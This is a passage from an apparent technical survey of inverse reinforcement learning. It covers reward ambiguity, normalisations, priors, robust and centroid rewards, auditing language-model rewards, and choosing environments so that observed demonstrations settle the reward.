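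Kang calls the zero-reward assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction. Some compatible reward always satisfies it, so demonstrations can never refute it. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) adds that the reference action and its reward can be chosen arbitrarily if the aim is only to find some reward compatible with the policy. The choice matters if the aim is to forecast behaviour in a changed environment, as the first two rows of the table show. Small errors in the assumed rewards also become larger errors in the inferred ones. If staying in state 1 really gives 1 more per step than staying in state 2, an observer who sets both to zero gets the reward for leaving state 1 wrong by 10, because staying there for ever yields 1/(1 − γ) = 10 times the reward for one step.

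A normalisation can also be based on evidence. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give the example of an outside option that plausibly has no immediate reward. *Reward Transfer* suggests using a second dataset that records the outcomes agents obtained in each state. If those agents have the same reward and policy as the demonstrator, the average outcome in a state gives the average reward that the normalisation needs.

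### Features, states, margins and priors

Maximum-entropy methods select the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Rewards that produce the same policy have the same likelihood, so choosing among them requires a further assumption, usually a list of features. Unlike a normalisation, a feature list restricts which policies the observer can explain, so demonstrations can sometimes refute it. But a wrong list may still fit perfectly. In the two-state example, a list whose only feature is being in state 2 fits exactly with a weight of 1.54, but the forecast will be wrong if the agent's true reward is the one in the last row of the table.

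The state-only reward of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If actions take effort, the method attributes that effort to states, even when the environment passes the linked-states test. Random transitions cause a separate problem. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* that the existing theory for adversarial methods does not apply to them and that performance suffers. Their method estimates the transition law and uses it in the shaping term, which improved results in randomised versions of simulated locomotion tasks.

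For a perfect demonstrator, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the demonstrated policy beat the next-best alternative by the largest margin. Suppose the forager always jumps, succeeds with probability 0.8, and gets berries worth g for an effort of c. If the observer allows g and c to range from 0 to 10, the margin 0.8g − c is largest when g = 10 and c = 0. This choice of reward is a convention, since a perfect demonstrator's choices don't show how much better they were than the alternatives. If the true values are g = 4 and c = 3, the forager would stop jumping once the success rate fell to 0.7, but an observer who used the maximum margin would expect it to keep jumping.

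Bayesian methods multiply a prior distribution over rewards by the likelihood. If two rewards produce the same policy, no amount of data changes the prior ratio of their probabilities. A common prior gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior favours some policies over others, because some are optimal for a larger share of these rewards. In the forager example, if g and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, jumping is optimal for only 40 per cent of the possible pairs, so the observer begins by expecting the forager to stay. Unlike a prior based on what similar agents are known to want, a uniform prior is a convention that depends on how the observer describes the reward.

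### When the choice makes no difference

In Skalse and colleagues' framework, whether ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. Ambiguity is harmless if all rewards that produce the same demonstrations also give the same answer for that use.

Comparing two policies in the original environment passes this test when the demonstrator is entropy-regularised. Under all four rewards in the table, an agent starting in state 1 earns 13.86 more by switching once and then staying put than by never leaving. Potential shaping changes the total for every policy equally, so it cancels from the comparison. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate differences between policies without identifying the reward. They treat log π(a|s) as the reward and derive confidence intervals for the result. The agent's response to losing an action is also determined, because the remaining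 actions still lead where they did before. Its response to a change in where an action leads is not determined, as the forecasts in the table show.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this condition is hard to verify outside simple cases and gives only a yes or a no. If two compatible rewards give slightly different answers, the problem fails the test even though the error would be small.

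### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Skalse and Abate extend the framework to errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour. Such an error is tolerable if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one for the intended use. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for this under three models of the demonstrator: perfect, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational. The Boltzmann-rational model uses the same exponential formula for choice probabilities as the entropy-regularised one, but its Q-values contain no bonus for randomness.

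A wrong temperature is often tolerable because, apart from shaping, it only rescales the inferred reward, which still ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. But an observer who assumes λ = 1 when the true value is 2 will overestimate how strongly the agent responds to a new incentive. Adding a reward of 1 for an action raises its log-odds by 0.5, not the 1 that the observer would predict.

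Other errors distort the inferred reward more. Suppose the demonstrator picks at random between two actions on 1 per cent of steps and takes the better one on the rest. It then takes the worse action 0.5 per cent of the time, whether that action's Q is lower by 0.1 or by 1,000. An observer who assumes entropy regularisation with λ = 1 will infer a difference of 5.3 in both cases. The logarithm in the policy formula also makes the inferred Q sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of rare actions. Lowering an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changes the behaviour but lowers its inferred Q by 2.3 relative to a common action, and this relative Q falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

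People depart from all three models. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than exponentially and are sensitive to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour does not easily solve the problem, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations always leaves degenerate solutions of this general kind.

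### The best worst case and the average

Lazzati and Metelli's robustness paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a number. The observer first specifies a loss, which measures how bad an answer would be if a given reward were the true one. The observer then finds each possible answer's largest loss over all the compatible rewards and picks the answer whose largest loss is smallest.

In their example, an agent, Alice, values three items on a road, and the observer wants to know how much more she would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The observer has one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Under the rewards compatible with this data, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82.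 An observer who picked an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the observer can't tell which way Alice would rather steer.

When the observer wants a reward as the answer, the robust choice is the centre of the feasible set, meaning the reward whose greatest distance from any member of the set is as small as possible. If the set is irregular, this reward may lie outside it.

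The worst case is finite only if the observer limits the size of the rewards. The choice of limit can greatly affect the result, and the demonstrations don't determine which limit is right. In the two-state example, if all the rewards lie within 2 of one another, the compatible rewards give a 45 to 84 per cent chance of "switch" after the change. If the rewards may differ by up to 4, the range widens to 24 to 93 per cent, and the midpoint moves from 64 to 58 per cent.

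Lazzati and Metelli's other proposal, the reward centroid, averages the compatible rewards instead of guarding against the worst one. To avoid the bias of the usual uniform prior, they limit the values and advantages that a reward produces (an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state). All the policies they consider then receive equal weight in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one. For a perfect demonstrator, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others in every state the demonstrator visits. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator who visits every state, it is log π(a|s), the reward in the last row of the table.

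Planning with either of these rewards favours repeating what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a ten-by-ten grid in which each arrow action moves the agent the opposite way from before. The resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. That is sensible if the demonstrator liked the actions themselves, but not if it wanted to get somewhere. For example, if a forager always jumped the stream, jumping still gets a reward of 1 after the stream becomes too wide to jump. An entropy-regularised agent with log π(a|s) as its reward would have a value of zero in every state, so it would keep the same policy under any transition law. Using the average therefore assumes that behaviour won't change when the environment does, which Lucas warned economists not to assume.

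### Few changes and few features

Ambiguity is worst when the reward may change at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with it by choosing the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each stretch for as long as one fixed reward can explain the choices, then starting a new stretch. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes, but if several rewards fit the same stretch, the algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

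The algorithm was tested on a five-by-five grid with known transitions, 50 steps per episode and five changes of reward. It found all five changes when given the exact policy, but needed a lot of data when the policies were estimated.

| Trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 3.5 |
| 4 million | 4.8 |
| 8 million | 5.0 |

With less data, the observer has to allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a history with fewer changes in preferences fits. Finding only one change in a small sample is therefore poor evidence that the agent's preferences were stable. If the agent's thirst grows slightly at every step, an observer who chooses the simplest history that fits may see a few sudden jumps instead.

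Their second rule assumes that the reward at every step is a combination of a few unknown features. They put each step's rewards in a column of a matrix and look for a compatible matrix of low rank. To do this, they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is easier than minimising its rank. In a test with two features, a home and a source of water, the method recovered both. The recovered reward also predicted behaviour almost as well as the true one after they added obstacles to the grid. But the true reward was built from two features, so the test only shows how the method performs when the assumption holds.

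### Demonstrators who are known to fall short

Demonstrators who perform badly can provide more evidence if the observer knows roughly how badly they perform. Suppose one forager is perfect and always jumps, which shows that 0.8g − c is at least 0. A novice never jumps, and the observer knows that the novice loses at most 1 by not jumping, so 0.8g − c is also at most 1. That rules out the maximum-margin choice of g = 10 and c = 0, but g = 4 and c = 3 remains possible. However, a wrong bound can rule out the true reward. If the true values are g = 10 and c = 3, the novice loses 5, so an observer who assumes a loss of at most 1 will discard them.

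*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for cases where no demonstrator is perfect. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on its loss, and the observer keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and it always shrinks the set if the new demonstrator's declared limit is below α/m, where α is the share of its discounted time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and m is the number of pairs already visited. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.005, on a scale where all the rewards add up to one.

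Demonstrators can be useful together even if each one is poor. In a grid with 20 shortcuts, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues gave each demonstrator knowledge of only one of them. Under the inferred reward, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall stayed near 0.55, because the method gives high reward to what the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

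They also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than a constant reward would do. This experiment measures how well the learned model ranks answers, not how much ambiguity remains.

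Much ambiguity remains, because a constant reward still satisfies every limit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore select the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy, such as the model before fine-tuning. This method is related to the maximum-margin rule, and it needs a baseline that is actually worse than the demonstrators. When the losses are unknown, the researchers suggest tuning the limits. The set of allowed rewards then shrinks whenever the user tightens a limit, even without new evidence.

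### What a narrow posterior shows

*The Alignment Auditor* applies Bayesian inference to language models. It treats each prompt as a state and each completed answer as an action. The episode ends after the answer, so there is no future value and potential shaping doesn't arise. The reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text, and each weight has a normal prior centred on zero. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a model trained to avoid toxic language and one from the original model. The paper measures ambiguity by the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior narrows.

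A wide posterior shows that many weights remain plausible given the data and the prior. A narrow one is harder to interpret, because the user can narrow it before seeing any data by choosing a tighter prior or fewer features. The posterior can also be narrow when the feature list omits what the model responds to.

The approximation can also narrow it. *The Alignment Auditor* approximates the posterior with independent normal distributions, one for each weight. Suppose two features always rise and fall together in the data, so the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data determine the sum with a variance of 0.01, the difference between the weights should keep its prior variance of 2. The approximation gives about 0.02, so the observer would seem to know how the reward divides between the two features even though the data contain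 no information about it.

This matters for the paper's main evidence on identifiability. With Llama-3.2-1B, processing the data in five rounds, each starting from the previous posterior, gave a posterior covariance with a log-determinant of −897, compared with −196 for a single round. Pairwise accuracy was about 75 per cent either way. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, so if both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation or the optimisation. If the single round used fewer pairs, some of the narrowing may come from the extra data in the five-round version. Across the model's 2,048 features, the difference of 701 means that the standard deviation of a typical weight is only about 16 per cent lower.

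The log-determinant also scales with the number of features, so it is a poor way to compare models. The paper reports −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B and interprets this as evidence that rewards become more identifiable in larger models. But that model has 4,096 features, and if both models started from the same prior, its posterior is wider per feature than the smaller model's.

The tests of usefulness are more informative. Trained on the reward inferred after one round, the original model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier used to train the demonstrator. This is good evidence that the later rewards can reduce toxicity in that model, whether or not they are unique. However, the comparison requires the true reward, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

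The spread of the posterior did help flag unusual inputs. It separated answers to prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted from answers to ordinary prompts far better than a toxicity score did. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the form of the model, since the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features.

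An auditor can check whether a narrow posterior comes from the data or from the assumptions by repeating the analysis with a wider prior and without assuming that the weights are independent. The spread of a combination of weights will hardly change if the data determine that combination, but will grow with the prior if they don't.

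## Which further environments would settle the reward?

A researcher can also reduce the ambiguity by watching the demonstrator in a different environment. For example, a psychologist can move the walls of a maze, and a robotics lab can change the weight of the objects a person handles. The task is to find environments in which the rewards that still fit the demonstrations predict different behaviour.

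Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse which environments would settle the reward of a perfect demonstrator when that reward depends only on the state. They mostly assume that the researcher sees the complete policy in each environment. They divide the ambiguity into two parts. Representational ambiguity is the freedom to add a constant to the reward or multiply it by a positive number, neither of which changes the optimal behaviour in any environment. Experimental ambiguity is whatever else the chosen environments leave open. Any two rewards that differ by more than a constant and a positive scale factor have different optimal policies in some environment, so observing the demonstrator there can distinguish them. Because a constant reward fits any behaviour, the researcher also has to assume that the reward is not constant.

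### Measuring a reward with gambles

If the researcher can set the transitions freely, a few environments are enough. Amin and Singh's method begins by pairing the states and letting the agent stay or switch within each pair, as in the two-state example. A perfect agent settles in the better state of each pair, so one environment eliminates half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.

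The researcher gives the best state a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble at α = 0.5, the state's reward is at most 0.5. The next environment then uses α = 0.75, and each choice halves the remaining range. One environment can include a gamble for every state, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest.

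Each choice by a perfect demonstrator still gives only an inequality, but the researcher can adjust the gambles until the upper and lower bounds on the reward are almost equal.

Few researchers can build such gambles, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of available environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards, whatever the agent does there. If the best strategy rules out a certain volume with n environments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume after at most n ln(V/ε), where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. Finding the exact greedy choice is usually too hard, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

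The main example is a maze with movable walls. An agent that always walks to cell x may value only x, or may also value cell y, but less. The researcher can test this by placing walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is four. If the discount factor is 0.8 and all other cells give no reward, an agent that goes to y must value it at least 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, as much as x. In simulations on ten-by-ten grids, one cell gave a reward of 10, five cells gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of its worst cell by more than 5 on average.

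### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Predicting an agent's behaviour in one new environment does not require fully identifying its reward, because all the rewards that fit the old demonstrations may lead to the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for entropy-regularised demonstrators. They extend the matrix from their two-environment rank condition to include the new environment, as if a third demonstrator had acted there. The two observed environments determine the behaviour in the new one if and only if this extension raises the matrix's rank by exactly |S|, the number of states.

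The third demonstrator would add |S| unknown values to the equations. If the rank also rises by |S|, the new equations only determine these values and do not rule out any of the rewards that fit the first two demonstrators. The third demonstrator must then behave the same way under all of those rewards. Like the rank condition, this test needs no demonstrations.

The investment model described earlier passes this test. Its reward isn't identifiable, but the firm's behavior in two environments, with productivity shock volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, determines how it would invest at a volatility of 0.6.

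Rolland and colleagues also tested a gridworld with wind that pushes the agent one extra cell. Each state combines one of 100 cells with one of four wind directions, giving 400 states. The agent can't influence the wind, so no number of demonstrators can identify the reward. Adding demonstrators who faced different mixtures of winds narrowed down the reward only up to the fourth demonstrator. The inferred reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it under a new mixture of winds behaved like one trained on the true reward.

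They conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. This is plausible because any mixture of four directions is a weighted sum of four independent mixtures. The result covers only changes in the wind. Shaping that depends on the agent's cell cannot be detected under any mixture, because the current wind and the action together determine the next cell. Reversing the effect of the arrow actions would make this shaping affect behaviour, and the prediction could then fail.

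Two demonstrators with different discount factors in the same environment are sometimes enough to predict a demonstrator with any other discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments where some action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent ends up in the same place whichever of the two actions it takes first. On an open grid, for example, going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. Moves at the edge of a grid don't commute, but the grid that Rolland and colleagues tried still passed the rank test. Cao and colleagues' three-state environment fails the test. There, a reward change can leave the behavior of the first two demonstrators the same but alter the behavior of a demonstrator with any third discount factor.

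### How different must the environments be?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example shows that passing a rank test isn't enough when the policies are estimated. In that example, the opposite of the true reward nearly fits both demonstrators. Mistaking one reward for the other matters in a new environment where an agent in the rewarded state can stay or leave, and always comes back after leaving. There, an agent with the true reward would leave 34 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward would leave 64 per cent of the time.

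Their second principal angle, which measures how far apart two environments are in the reward changes they hide, leads to a guarantee for every possible new environment. Suppose each demonstrator's policy comes within ε̂ of the best attainable total under the inferred reward. Then a policy planned with that reward falls short of the best one, under the true reward, by at most a constant times

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2),

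where θ is the angle. Each demonstrator confines the true reward to a band around the inferred one. The two bands cross, and the smaller the angle, the longer the region where they overlap. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

The constant is too large for the bound to be useful in planning how much data to collect. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant exceeds 10¹⁶. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that such constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. Their simulations support the weaker claim that wider angles help. They inferred a reward from two demonstrators in a gridworld, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the inferred rewards then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid where the effects of the actions were swapped.

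One demonstrator can be enough if the new environment resembles the old one. The bound is then the larger of two terms. The first shrinks as the inferred reward fits the demonstrator better. The second depends on the largest principal angle between the two environments, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also starts from a single source environment, but its normalisation removes the ambiguity beforehand, so only estimation error remains. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it in the target environment passes any error in solving the source equations directly into the plan. The paper instead proposes solving the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of that error but not the effect of misestimated source transitions.

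The paper compares the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. With 2,500 source episodes, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error of the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment policies' loss relative to the best policy fell much less, from 0.171 to 0.168. Both approaches also assume a reward for giving no treatment, and if that assumption is wrong, they converge to the same wrong reward.

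### Choosing the next environment

When demonstrations are hard to collect, each one should come from the most useful environment available. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) keep a probability distribution over state-only rewards. For each environment, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss relative to an agent that knows the reward, then choose the environment where this loss is largest. If the loss is zero in every available environment, planning with the average reward is optimal in all of them, so the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless there.

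In one maze used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a demonstrator walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. If the maze never changed, the demonstrator would keep visiting the same goal, and the observer would learn nothing about the other two. One trajectory in each of three mazes chosen by the method revealed all three goals and most of the lava. The researchers also adapted the method to large and continuous environments, but they don't prove how many demonstrations it needs.

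Villin and colleagues give such a guarantee by choosing environments according to the information they provide. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that episodes have a fixed length, and that the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known temperature λ. In each round, the researcher picks one environment from a finite list.

They describe each environment by an information matrix,

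H = (1/λ) E[A Aᵀ],

where the average is over the demonstrator's trajectories. The vector A has one entry per feature. It adds up, over all the decisions in a trajectory, how much the chosen action raised the expected total of that feature above the demonstrator's average from the same state. The matrix measures how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the weights. If a change has no effect on behaviour, the matrix gives it zero information.

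Suppose an entropy-regularised forager is at a stream where jumps succeed with probability 0.8. At λ = 1, the log-odds of jumping are 0.8g − c, where g is the value of the berries and c is the effort. Raising g by 1 and c by 0.8 leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the information matrix is zero in that direction. The forager's choices at a second stream, where jumps succeed with probability 0.2, would reveal the change. If the true values are g = 4 and c = 2, 100 choices at each stream determine g with a standard error of about 0.56. If the second stream had a success rate of 0.79 instead, the standard error would be about 33.

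The reward directions that an environment can reveal don't depend on the reward itself, so Villin and colleagues compute them before any demonstrations by simulating an agent that chooses its actions at random. But the reward does affect how much information the demonstrations provide. A forager that almost always jumps provides very little, because its choices would barely change if the berries were worth slightly more.

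For this reason, their algorithm has two phases. In the warm-up, the researcher goes through the environments in turn to get a reasonable first estimate of the reward. In the active phase, they use the current estimate to calculate each environment's information matrix and pick the environment with the largest information gain. An environment's information gain is the information it would add divided by the information already collected, measured in the direction of reward variation where this ratio is largest.

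The same ratio controls how badly the inferred reward can perform. Errors are largest in directions with little accumulated information, and they reduce performance most in environments where behaviour is sensitive to those directions. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest performance guarantee, and a demonstration there improves that guarantee most.

After n rounds with m trajectories each, the worst loss in any environment on the list is at most of order

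d* d_U / (nm),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments on the list reveal between them, and d* is a related number that is larger when transitions are noisy. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trajectories, as in the fast rates for a fixed environment. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For going through the list in turn throughout, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d_U, so the proven advantage of active choice exists only when there are more environments than directions.

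For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term proportional to how much behaviour there depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this bias. For example, if none of the available streams has fish, watching more jumps won't show what the forager would do for a fish. The only remedy is to add an environment that reveals the missing direction.

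### How much does active choice save?

Villin and colleagues tested their method on simulated demonstrators, collecting one trajectory per round. They used lists of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. Active choice had no advantage when all ten environments revealed the same information. The table shows results for diverse lists, in which the differences between pairs of environments were either all similar or a mixture of large and small. Each value is the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 trajectories, multiplied by 100.

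| How the training environments were chosen | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When all the environments on a list differ to a similar degree, using a variety of them matters more than choosing them actively. Going through them in turn removes most of the error that remains with one fixed environment, and active choice follows nearly the same order. When the degree of difference varies, active choice concentrates on environments that share a lot with the rest of the list and on the one least like the others. On these lists, copying the demonstrator's policy from one environment gave an error of 20.01, lower than inferring a reward from one environment and planning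 with it.

The savings were larger in 100 random 49-cell mazes, where the agent is rewarded for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Active choice from the start needed 20 trajectories to reach the accuracy that going through the mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with a warm-up matched active choice from the start after about 60 trajectories.

The active rule often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the agent wanders evenly, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. Environment design would tend to avoid such a maze, because when no policy does much better than any other, not knowing the reward barely affects performance. Environment design also takes more computation, since the number of planning problems it solves in each round grows with both the length of the list and the number of rounds so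 far. The active rule reuses policies already computed to estimate the reward.

### What the guarantee requires

The researcher has to know or be able to simulate the transitions of every environment on the list to compute optimal policies and information matrices. Villin and colleagues therefore restrict their study to finite lists of small environments. For larger problems, they suggest using the last layer of a neural network as features, but they haven't tested this.

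The demonstrator must also keep the same reward in every environment and respond optimally to each new one. If the assumed temperature is slightly wrong, the guarantee gains an error term that grows with the square of the mismatch, and further demonstrations don't remove this term. The theory doesn't cover perfect demonstrators. The researcher can approximate one with a very low temperature, but the constants in the bounds then grow.

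The warm-up is the weakest part of the guarantee. It has to continue until the researcher has enough information in every direction that the list can reveal, and how long this takes depends on the unknown reward. For episodes of ten decisions, feature vectors of length at most one, λ = 1, 20 directions and a 5 per cent risk of error, the condition can't hold before about four million trajectories. In the experiments, the warm-up took up a third of the 100-trajectory budget, and results were better without it. The experiments are therefore evidence for the selection rule but don't test the theorem.

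Villin and colleagues do give an upper limit on the length of the warm-up, and the researcher can compute this limit without knowing the reward. It replaces the unknown information with a worst case over all rewards of a given size. In the same example, if the weight vector has length at most one, this multiplies the limit by at least e¹¹⁰, or more than 10⁴⁷, so they set the length of the warm-up by hand.
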